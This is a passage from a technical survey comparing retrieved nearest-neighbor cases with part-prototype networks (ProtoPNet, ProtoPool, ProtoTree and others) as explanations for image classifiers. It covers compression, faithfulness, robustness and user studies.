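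Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted typical examples instead, so that a specialist could get to know a dataset from a short list. Their method draws a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each selected example. The balls of a class should contain as many of its own training examples as possible and as few as possible from other classes. The method minimizes

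$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \sum_{j,l} \alpha_j^{(l)},$$

where $\alpha_j^{(l)}$ is 1 if example $j$ serves as a prototype of class $l$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\xi_i$ is 1 if example $i$ lies in no ball of its own class, and $\eta_i$ counts the balls of other classes that contain it. The price of a prototype, $\lambda$, is usually $1/n$ for $n$ training examples, so it only breaks ties.

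Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large collections, so a greedy program adds the example with the largest net gain at each step. A photograph that would newly cover eight birds of species A and wrongly cover one of species B gains $7 - \lambda$. Another that would newly cover nine of species A and wrongly cover four of species B gains $5 - \lambda$, so the program adds the first photograph.

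Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Their most accurate version kept 3,372 as prototypes and misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% for the nearest neighbor among all 7,291. The 2.49% is slightly low because they chose the best radius on the same test images. The number kept varied greatly by digit. The program kept 7 of 1,005 ones, which people write in much the same way, but 661 of 731 twos. The first prototype it selected, a one, covered 986 of the ones.

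After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only itself. Bien and Tibshirani summarized the collection visually with the first 88, so the most accurate classifier needed about 38 times as many examples as the summary.

A short list of typical examples can leave out whole groups. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides of the same title, describes the two sets as majorities and minorities. The method, MMD-critic, is named for the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far a selection departs from the full collection:

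$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,z)} + \overline{k(z,z')}.$$

Here $k$ is a similarity, $x$ and $x'$ are training examples, $z$ and $z'$ are selected ones, and each bar means an average over all pairs.

A made-up example shows why criticisms help. Suppose a species has 24 photographs of males and 6 of females, with similarity 1 within a sex and 0 between the sexes. Selecting two males gives $0.68 - 1.60 + 1 = 0.08$, while selecting one male and one female gives $0.68 - 1.00 + 0.50 = 0.18$. With only two prototypes, minimizing the measure therefore selects two males, and a person would never see a female unless a criticism showed one. With five prototypes, four males and one female match the collection's proportions exactly. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues found that the prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data.

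Merging examples can compress a collection further than selecting them. Chang (1974) repeatedly merged the two nearest prototypes of the same class as long as accuracy held, and reduced 514 cases of liver disease to 34 prototypes. But a merged prototype no longer corresponds to any one patient.

### Four images per class

Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, first use averages of image embeddings and then return to real images. Their classifier divides each class's training images into four clusters, averages the embeddings in each cluster, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. They train the network and the clusters together. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the classifier stores 4,000 vectors instead of 1.2 million images.

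To tie the averages to real images, Wang and colleagues trained normally for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) and then replaced each average with the embedding of its closest training image. During the last ten epochs, the network kept changing and the program updated each stored vector to its image's new embedding. The results with a ResNet-50 were:

| Classifier | Stored vectors | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy |
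|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 1,000 | 100 | 76.20% |
| Four averages per class | 4,000 | 100 | 76.49% |
| Four real images per class | 4,000 | 100 | 76.37% |
| Four averages per class | 4,000 | 130 | 76.64% |
| Neighbor vote | 1.2 million | 130 | 76.57% |

Using real images lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. The network had ten epochs to adapt, so the drop right after the replacement may have been larger. Even so, this is good evidence that a classifier can use a few whole, real images per class with almost no drop in accuracy. Most of the accuracy comes from the first vector per class. With a deeper network, one average per class reached 77.31%, and four reached 77.80%.

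A complete explanation is still long. Wang and colleagues write each prediction as a rule. For example, an image shows a goose if it resembles one of the four stored goose images more than any image of another class. There are 3,996 images of other classes, so the full rule contains 15,984 comparisons. To explain a single prediction, they show only the closest stored image from each of the four highest-scoring classes.

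### Sharing and pruning part-prototypes

ProtoPNet gives every species its own prototypes, even when two species have the same white belly. Its own pruning method removes at most 30% of them, according to Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*. Their model starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes across species. Distance between vectors is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because ProtoPNet's separation loss pushes the patches of one species away from the prototypes of others. ProtoPShare instead compares the scores that two prototypes, $p$ and $\tilde p$, give to the same training images:

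$$\text{similarity}(p,\tilde p) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \big(g(x,p) - g(x,\tilde p)\big)^2},$$

where $g(x,p)$ is the best score of $p$ anywhere in image $x$. If one prototype scores 2.4, 0.5 and 1.1 on three photographs and another scores 2.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the squared differences add up to 0.06 and the similarity is 16.7. The program removes one prototype of each highly similar pair, lets its species use the other, and retrains the last layer before the next round of merging.

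With a ResNet-34, ProtoPShare reached 74.7% accuracy on CUB with 400 prototypes. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start reached 72.6%, so it was better to learn many prototypes and merge them than to learn few. But a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes reached 79.5%, so merging lowered accuracy by about five points.

ProtoPool avoids most of this loss by learning which prototypes to share during training. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) give each species ten slots, which are filled from a pool of 202 prototypes shared by all species. Each slot starts with an equal probability for every prototype in the pool and gradually settles on one. A penalty makes two slots of a species less likely to end up with the same prototype. Without this penalty, accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from 85.5% to 82.4%.

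ProtoPool has a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but it can still use ten of them to score a species. Accuracy stopped rising at about 200 prototypes in the pool and about ten prototype slots per species. A class may actually use fewer prototypes than it has slots. On Stanford Cars, Rymarczyk and colleagues report that a prototype belongs to 2.73 classes on average. With 195 prototypes and 196 car models, that would mean an average of fewer than three prototypes per model, although they also say that most prototypes belong to five classes.

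Sharing does shorten a comparison between two species. Suppose the invented bird's prototype B2 is merged into A2, so that both species use A2 with weight 1. The model then stores five prototypes instead of six, but each species still has three lines:

| | Own first prototype | Shared A2 | Own third prototype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 4.56 |
| Species B | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 3.63 |

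The shared line adds the same amount to both totals, so a person comparing A with B can skip it. A's lead has fallen from 1.30 to 0.93 because A2 matches the photograph better than B2 did.

ProtoTree shortens the explanation by arranging its prototypes in a decision tree. Each fork has one prototype, and the network sends an image one way if it contains something similar and the other way if not. The CUB tree starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most of its end points either clearly favor one species or give all species nearly equal probabilities. Nauta and colleagues remove the end points where no species has a probability above 1%, which leaves about 202 prototypes and changes the accuracy of 82.2% by about 0.01 percentage points.

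During training, every image goes down all branches at once, with a different weight on each. At test time, the program can follow only the most probable path, which gives the same prediction for 99.9% of the images. That path has 8.3 prototypes on average, and between three and nine:

| Classifier on CUB | Stored | Used for one prediction | Shown for the predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote | 5,994 images | 20 | up to 5 |
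| ProtoPNet | 2,000 prototypes | 2,000 | up to 10 |
| ProtoPool | 202 prototypes | 202 | up to 10 |
| ProtoTree, single path | 202 prototypes | 3 to 9 | 3 to 9 |

Some of ProtoTree's steps rely on a feature being absent. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye. For the last step, a person sees a patch that the bird does not match. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path made up mostly of absences is not very informative, since many birds other than sparrows also lack red feathers and a long beak.

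### Accuracy against the number of units

Dividing accuracy by the number of stored examples gives a misleading measure. A program that stores one bird and always names its species is right about 0.5% of the time on CUB, or 0.5 points per example. ProtoPool, at 85.5% with 202 prototypes, gets only 0.42. It makes more sense to compare the accuracies of models that use the same encoder:

| Model | Encoder and its earlier training | Stored units | CUB accuracy |
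|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 202 | 80.3% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5% |
| Neighbor vote | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 5,994 | 85.5% |

The last two rows are the closest comparison between the two kinds of example. ProtoPool matches the neighbor vote with a thirtieth as many units. However, ProtoPool trained its encoder and prototypes together, so the two methods use different embeddings. Its units are also smaller, since each is a patch vector rather than the embedding of a whole photograph.

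On CUB, the number of prototypes or photographs matters less than the encoder. With a ResNet-34, TesNet beat ProtoPool by only 2.4 points with ten times as many prototypes. Switching to an iNaturalist encoder raised the neighbor vote's accuracy by 30.7 points without adding photographs. The number of prototypes may matter somewhat more for cars, where TesNet reached 92.6% with 1,960 prototypes and ProtoPool reached 89.3% with 195.

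More recent figures also depend heavily on the encoder. DINOv3's 92.4% came from a linear layer that uses one weight vector for each of the 200 species, not photographs, so it doesn't measure how accurate a neighbor vote would be with the same embeddings. The most accurate cosine versions of ProtoPNet reached 86.5% with a ResNet-50 and would have kept only about 580 distinct prototypes from an initial 2,000.

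Combining several models raises accuracy but also increases all three counts. Chen and colleagues added the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% on cropped bird images, compared with 80.2% for their best single model, but used 30 lines per species instead of ten. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, with about 1,000 prototypes and up to 45 steps per prediction.

Compression saves little memory on a collection as small as CUB. Its 5,994 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each contain 12.3 million numbers in total, and the ResNet-50 that produces them has 23.5 million parameters without its last layer. Replacing the embeddings with ProtoTree's 202 prototypes of 256 numbers each reduces the combined total by about a third. Compression matters much more on ImageNet, where embeddings of the same length would take up about 100 times as much space as the network.

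### What compression loses

Rare cases are the easiest to lose, even when they help the classifier. In the digit experiment, 2,914 prototypes covered only themselves. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the program never adds such a prototype, because the penalty for adding it is greater than the gain from covering one example. But the test error kept falling as Bien and Tibshirani lowered $\lambda$, so these unusual digits improved the classifier.

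Storing rare cases doesn't guarantee that they will change the prediction. Suppose a photograph of a young bird has 20 nearest neighbors. Two show young birds of the same species, with similarity 0.90, and the other 18 show adults of another species, with similarity 0.70. A majority vote picks the wrong species, 18 to 2. Under the exponential rule with temperature 0.07, each of the two close matches weighs 17.4 times as much as one of the others, so the correct species wins by 34.8 to 18. A compressed collection might contain neither young bird, and then no voting rule could help.

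A fixed number of examples per class treats variable and uniform classes alike. ProtoPNet gives every species ten prototypes, whether or not males, females and young birds look different, while Bien and Tibshirani's method kept 7 images of the digit 1 and 661 of the digit 2. Deep Nearest Centroids is more restrictive because it also pushes the four clusters in each class toward equal size. If 5% of the goose images show goslings, those images can't form their own cluster, and the real image that later represents the cluster they join will probably show an adult.

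When species share a prototype, a person can no longer assume that its patch is an earlier example of the predicted species. In one case, ProtoPShare merged 18 prototypes from 17 species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings, into one. A single patch then represents all 17 species. It may accurately show a bright belly, but for 16 of them it comes from a different species. ProtoPool's projection can have the same effect, since it searches the patches of every species that uses the prototype.

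Correcting a mistake is also harder after compression. If a photograph is mislabeled, the owner of a neighbor classifier can delete it so that it no longer affects the vote, although it may still have influenced the encoder's training. In a model with learned prototypes, the photograph may have shifted several vectors without being the source image of any, so removing its influence requires retraining.

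These losses may have little effect on accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' EEG model, returning to the full set of recordings barely changed accuracy, but specialists much preferred the resulting matches.

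## Which explanation is more faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the prediction. A neighbor vote is arguably more faithful than part-prototypes if the program shows every neighbor and its weight. Part-prototype scores add up just as exactly, but the pictures shown with them are accurate only under further conditions. Neither kind of example explains why the network embeds two things close together.

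### The argument for retrieved cases

The case for retrieved examples rests on three premises:

1. Each displayed case is a real training image with its recorded label.
2. Its similarity and label entered the computation of the prediction.
3. The displayed votes add up to the output.

If all three conditions hold, a person with the photographs, the similarities and the voting rule can recompute the model's answer, so the explanation covers every step from the embeddings to the label.

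The first premise usually holds, apart from engineering faults such as an outdated index. A retrieved case is real even when its label is wrong, and the wrong label is still counted in the vote.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the classifier. If the stored images are deleted, a classifier that works by a vote among neighbors can't make a prediction, while an ordinary network that retrieves neighbors after its prediction gives the same answer as before. Chen and colleagues likewise pointed out that explanations built from prototypes outside the model's computation are not always faithful to its decisions.

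A case can also be part of the computation without adding a countable vote. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model, ImageNet photographs, each with its 50 nearest neighbors and their labels. Gemini's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 69.6% without the neighbors and 83.5% for a plain neighbor vote. The second premise holds because the neighbors clearly affected Gemini's answers, but the third fails because those answers are not produced by summing votes.

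### Voters that stay off the screen

The third premise also fails when a program shows only some of the neighbors that vote. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier shows at most five of its 20, all from the winning class. Suppose 11 neighbors belong to species A and 9 to species B. The person sees five photographs of A, and might see the same five if all 20 neighbors belonged to A. Without those five votes, A would lose 6 to 9 in the first case and win 15 to 0 in the second. The person can tell from the confidence figure, 55% or 100%, whether any neighbors voted for another species, but not which species.

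When an explanation shows only some of the neighbors, the share of the vote it omits depends on the voting rule. Geirhos and colleagues weight each neighbor by $1/(2 + \text{rank})$. If the nearest neighbor has rank 0, the five nearest hold 55% of the total weight among 20 neighbors and 35% among 100.

If the classifier uses only the nearest neighbor, one photograph is the complete explanation, but accuracy is somewhat lower. On ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues report 81.1% accuracy with the single nearest neighbor and 83.6% with their rank-weighted vote. *COMIX* (2025), which classifies with nearest neighbors and selected image features, reports a similar trade-off between performance and concise explanations.

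The person also needs to know the weights, which determine how much each retrieved photograph counts in the vote. In one example from Geirhos and colleagues, the five nearest photographs all look sensible but have four different labels, and the vote is wrong. When the program reduces the weight of stored images that often contributed to errors on the training set, two of the five lose influence and the same photographs produce a correct vote.

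Even a complete list of votes leaves out any influence that the training images had on the encoder.

### Neighbors fetched after the prediction

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested ways of choosing similar training examples for models that classify by other means. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its users, and they designed minimal tests for both:

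- **Model randomization** concerns faithfulness. The program ranks the training examples by relevance to an input, once with the trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. If the rankings agree, they don't depend on what the model learned.
- **Identical class** concerns plausibility. The top-ranked example should have the label that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass** also concerns plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two and trained on the merged labels. The top-ranked example should still come from the input's original class.

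They ran the tests on two collections each of images, texts and tables. The average results for five of the 14 methods were:

| Basis of the ranking | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
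| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer is close to the usual method for retrieving cases. In about 11% of the tests, its top example had a different label from the model's prediction. This mismatch can't occur in a one-nearest-neighbor classifier, because the neighbor's label is the prediction.

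Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient method. A loss gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's weights during training. For a simple linear classifier, the similarity of two gradients is

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs, and each $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities after subtracting 1 from the entry for the example's label. For the test input, that label is the predicted one.

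Suppose the model gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for species A, B and C, so it predicts A and $r$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training photograph of A with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a first factor of 0.98, and a training photograph of B with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a first factor of −0.79. If their input similarities are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, their scores are 0.49 and −0.71, so the method ranks the A photograph higher even though the B photograph is much more similar as an input. The 99.6% therefore partly reflects the use of labels in the ranking, and it doesn't show that the chosen examples affected the prediction.

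The influence function estimates how much the loss on the test input would rise if a training example were left out of training. This is closer to a causal question, but the method scored poorly on both tests of plausibility. A low plausibility score doesn't by itself make a ranking unfaithful, since an image of another class may have shaped the model. But Hanawa and colleagues found that a few examples with very large gradients were repeatedly retrieved for different inputs, so the low scores are at least partly an artifact of their gradient size.

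A designer can avoid the problem by replacing the classifier. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) swaps the last layer of a trained network for a nearest-prototype classifier and reports no effect on performance. The prototypes then produce the new classifier's answers, but they don't necessarily explain the original network's, because two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about individual photographs.

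### The argument for part-prototypes

ProtoPNet's score for a species is a weighted sum of its similarity scores, so the parallel argument also starts from addition. It needs one more premise than the argument for whole cases:

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Each prototype is a real training patch | Projection, with only last-layer training after it |
| Its score entered the computation | The architecture; true with or without projection |
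| The displayed scores add up to the output | Showing every contributing prototype and its weight |
| The picture shows what the network compared | Accurate localization |

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, consider the reasoning of these models correct by design, because the model and the explanation are the same function. They make one exception, for the step that turns vectors into pictures. That step matters a great deal, because most people will see only the pictures. If the projection gap remains or the box marks the wrong pixels, a person can misunderstand what the arithmetic refers to, even when it is exact.

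Most displays also show only part of the sum. If a program shows only A1, the invented bird's best match, the person sees 2.40 of species A's 4.56 points and none of species B's 3.26. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) assesses prototype quality with the five most active prototypes per image, since explanations usually show only a few. That is a reasonable test of the display, but it leaves out ProtoPNet's other 1,995 prototypes.

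The person also needs the sign of each weight. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that last-layer training gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own class. A close match to such a prototype lowers the score of the species it is supposed to represent, but a display of matching patches without weights would suggest that the match raises the score.

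According to Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPool scores a prototype by taking the highest similarity on its map and subtracting the average of the whole map. If the best-matching patch scores 2.40 and the average is 0.40, the prototype contributes 2.00. If the same patch scores 2.40 in a photograph where the average is 0.90, the prototype contributes 1.50, and the matched patch alone can't explain the difference.

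An explanation that lists all 20 neighbors in a vote is about as long as a full ProtoPNet comparison of two species, but it is easier to display faithfully because it doesn't need a box to mark part of each image.

### Why two things count as similar

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) treats a nearest-neighbor classifier as a prototype model with an unlimited number of prototypes. Retrieved cases and part-prototypes therefore share a weakness as explanations, since both use distances in the embedding to explain the output without explaining how those distances arise.

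Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call it "overly simplistic" to treat neighbor classifiers as self-explanatory, since the neighbors don't show which features mattered. They look for a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. Suppose inputs have three features, each 0 or 1, and the positive examples are (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), while the other five combinations are negative. The third feature alone is a sufficient reason for classifying (0,0,0) as negative, because every positive example has a 1 in that position.

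Barceló and colleagues also look for the smallest change that alters the label. For one handwritten 4, changing 13 of the 784 pixels made a one-neighbor classifier return 9. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, but they computed explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. The approach works well when the features are pixels or named measurements, but for an embedding it would return coordinates with no obvious meaning.

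Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does. They tested each direction of this condition on CUB.

In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to see, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The aim was to make a prototype match a different part of the bird. In one example, a prototype showing a head matched the bird's stomach after the change, with an even higher score than it had given the real head, and the model still named the right species. They then measured how often they could move at least one of the five best matches, using 200 correctly classified photographs. They repeated the test after adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images:

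| Base network | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The remedy helps, but a loss of about 20 points of accuracy makes it hard to recommend.

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. Three ProtoPNets scored between 80.2% and 82.1% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only between 44.8% and 49.6% on the original, uncompressed ones. The models had learned to use the compression as a clue, but their explanations still showed plausible heads and wings.

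In the noise experiment, the explanation was faithful to the network, which did match the stomach to the head prototype. The match looks strange because the network and people judge similarity differently. In the compression experiment, the explanation omitted a clue that affected a large share of the predictions. Every score was correct, but a person would have misunderstood why the score was high.

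Retrieved cases would probably have the same problem. A network that uses compression as a clue would tend to retrieve other compressed photographs, but a person would just see birds of the right species. Averaging 49 latent patches might dilute noise confined to one spot, but ordinary networks also average their patches and are still easy to mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, so this is an inference.

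A model can classify images well even when its prototypes show the wrong kind of object. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, report a bird classifier that kept 85% accuracy with prototypes taken from images of cars.

### Consistency and stability scores

Huang and colleagues proposed two measures that need no human judges. Both use the 15 body parts annotated on the CUB photographs. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, the program centers a 72-by-72-pixel box on the peak of the enlarged score map and lists the body parts inside it.

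A prototype counts as consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the photographs:

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big(\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of prototypes and $a_{ij}$ is the share of photographs in which part $i$ lies in the box of prototype $j$. With 30 test photographs, a prototype that lands on the beak 25 times passes and one that does so 23 times fails. The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the list of parts stays the same after the program adds random noise.

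With a ResNet-34, the results in percent were:

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Model of Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Across five base networks, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, so most of its prototypes did not reliably match one body part. This weakens the case for naming a prototype after a single patch. Low consistency doesn't prove the scores are unfaithful, since a prototype can stand for a color instead of a body part. The measure also relies on enlarged score maps, so some failures may come from localization rather than the prototype.

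One of the repairs Huang and colleagues propose bears directly on faithfulness. Their score aggregation module computes each species' score only from that species' own prototypes, always with positive weights, so a match can no longer count against the prototype's own species. In the ResNet-34 model, it raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5% and accuracy from 82.3% to 83.6%. A second module trains the deep feature map to keep the spatial pattern of an earlier layer, whose cells depend on smaller regions of the image. Adding it raised consistency to 70.6%. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) later reported consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above prior work with four base networks.

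### Replies and repairs

Defenders of both methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to describe every step. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that part-prototype models deliberately leave the base network's calculations out of their explanations. On this view, the explanation begins with the similarity scores and is faithful from there on. This defense is fair as long as the designer states the limit, but the compression experiment shows that it doesn't support the stronger claim that the person now knows why the model chose species A.

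Other replies are meant to make the similarity itself more informative. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed half of the training images across all species, so compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose to between 76.3% and 77.7%, and the scores of the top prototypes changed much less when the compression was removed, although the problem didn't disappear. This method works only for a clue that the designer already suspects.

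Elhadri and colleagues review several fixes that are more general than showing more patches or separating color from shape. ProtoFlow learns invertible representations, so closeness in the embedding should correspond better to closeness between images. Other methods use people's judgments to select or remove prototypes, which can lower accuracy when the model's useful features don't match human intuition.

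The survey also considers using a vision-language model to describe a match in words, such as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring". The description may be easy to understand, but it gives what a second model found in the patch, not what the classifier used. Changing a property such as color and measuring the score again tests the classifier more directly. Elhadri and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate these explanations. They also note that training the same model again can produce different prototypes.

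### A removal test for both kinds of example

A fair comparison would remove the displayed examples and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after random removals. It could run as follows:

1. Train one encoder, freeze it, and build both classifiers on it from the same training photographs.
2. For each test photograph, record the predicted species and its probability or share of the vote.
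3. Remove the displayed units without retraining anything, and recompute.
4. Restore them, remove the same number of units at random, and recompute. Repeat this many times and take the average.

The result depends strongly on which units the random control is drawn from. Five photographs drawn from all 5,994 in CUB would include one of the 20 voters only about 1.7% of the time, so almost any display would look faithful by comparison. Drawing only from the units that took part in the prediction is a stricter control, and drawing only from those that supported the predicted species is stricter still.

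The invented bird shows how much this matters. Suppose each program displays the two strongest units for species A. The neighbor vote uses the exponential rule with five voters, and the prototype model has six prototypes:

| Share or probability of A | Neighbor vote | Part-prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| All units present | 72% | 79% |
| Without the two displayed units | 26% | 7% |
| Without two random units, any species (average) | 69% | 64% |
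| Without two random units of species A (average) | 43% | 17% |

Removing the displayed units lowers A's figure more than removing random units of any species does, by 43 points for the vote and 57 for the prototypes. When the random units all come from species A, the difference is 17 points for the vote and 10 for the prototypes. Changing only the control reverses the ranking of the two methods. A study would need to report both controls and use many photographs.

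If neighbors are retrieved only after an ordinary network has classified an image, removing any of them does not change the prediction. Removing images before training would be a different test, because it would also measure their effect on the encoder. This test would need much more computation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that leaving out each ImageNet training image in turn would require training 1.28 million models.

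*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that it is often unclear how to delete a concept, and that deleting one may produce a representation unlike anything the model normally receives. The second problem matters little for a neighbor vote, because a collection with five fewer photographs is still an ordinary collection. Setting a prototype's score to zero is more artificial, because even a poor match usually scores slightly higher, so a study could also try replacing the score with the prototype's average.

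No published study appears to have run this comparison between retrieved cases and part-prototypes. Several have done parts of it:

- *Beyond Patches* (2025) removes the most active concepts of a part-prototype model one after another and measures the fall in confidence. It interprets a larger fall as greater faithfulness, without subtracting the effect of random removals.
- *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes random and reversed rankings as controls and keeps the classifier frozen. But it deletes segments of the input rather than prototypes, and its data are time series.
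- *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) removes prototypes from a trained skin cancer classifier, to correct the model rather than to test an explanation.

The 22 measures of Schlinge and colleagues do not include removing prototypes or using a neighbor classifier. *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) For Explainable Image Classification Via Prototypes* (2024) reports a "faithfulness score" calculated from the model's class scores. Correct predictions count as positive and wrong ones as negative, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a poor classifier would score badly.

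The skin cancer study also shows why a removal test shouldn't allow replacements. Removing 10 of the classifier's 21 prototypes lowered accuracy substantially. The program then sampled 25 new prototypes, of which 9 focused mainly on the background. Without those 9, the remaining 27 prototypes matched the original accuracy. If a test let new prototypes or the next nearest photographs replace the removed ones, a displayed example could appear unimportant just because the training set contained a good substitute.

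## Which explanation helps people more

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the person who sees it. No published study appears to have compared retrieved cases with part-prototypes on the same model and task. Separate studies suggest that people prefer part-prototypes, and that both kinds of explanation can make wrong predictions convincing. People spotted more errors when the program marked matching patches on whole photographs or showed cases from rival classes.

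### Four tasks that measure different things

| Task | What a participant does |
|---|---|
| Preference | Rates explanations or picks a favorite |
| Predicting the output | Guesses from the explanation which class the model chose |
| Detecting errors | Accepts or rejects the model's answer |
| Deciding with help | Gives an answer of their own, with and without the explanation |

Success at one task doesn't imply success at another, because people can use different information for each. The scoring sheet for the invented bird gives species A 4.56 points and species B 3.26. A person can predict that the model chose A by comparing the totals, without looking at the photograph. If the bird is really a B, that person has predicted the output correctly but missed the error. An ornithologist might reject the model's answer from the photograph alone.

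*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows this gap in experiments with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, participants saw a model's ten most active prototypes for an image, each with its match, relative score and class number, and guessed the model's answer. They guessed ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96.01% of the time. In another experiment, participants judged only 40.41% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar.

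So people could follow the vote without finding the matches convincing, perhaps just by noticing which class number appeared most often near the top of the list. The 96.01% is also somewhat inflated, because Davoodi and colleagues left out images where the ten prototypes alone gave a different prediction from the full model.

### Retrieved cases, heatmaps and no explanation

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 online participants to accept or reject a network's answers. About half worked on ImageNet and the others on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. The network classified a third of the test images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third had been altered with faint noise that made it misclassify them.

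Everyone saw the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and some saw the three nearest training images of the predicted class, which the program fetched after the prediction. Each explanation had at least 30 participants. Their average accuracy, with the standard deviation between people, was:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
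| Nothing else | 72.44% ± 8.25 | 61.71% ± 11.39 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% ± 8.11 | 60.56% ± 9.27 |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.85% ± 6.88 | 56.67% ± 10.57 |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.08% ± 5.86 | 57.20% ± 10.58 |

On ImageNet, the neighbors helped people significantly more than GradCAM did. They also led no explanation by 3.6 points, but the study doesn't list that difference as significant. On dogs, the neighbors were significantly worse than no explanation.

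The likely reason is how well people know the classes. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, people could see the mistake from three photographs of lorikeets, because the colors were plainly different. But when it confused two similar breeds, the nearest photographs of the wrong breed looked almost the same as the animal in the image.

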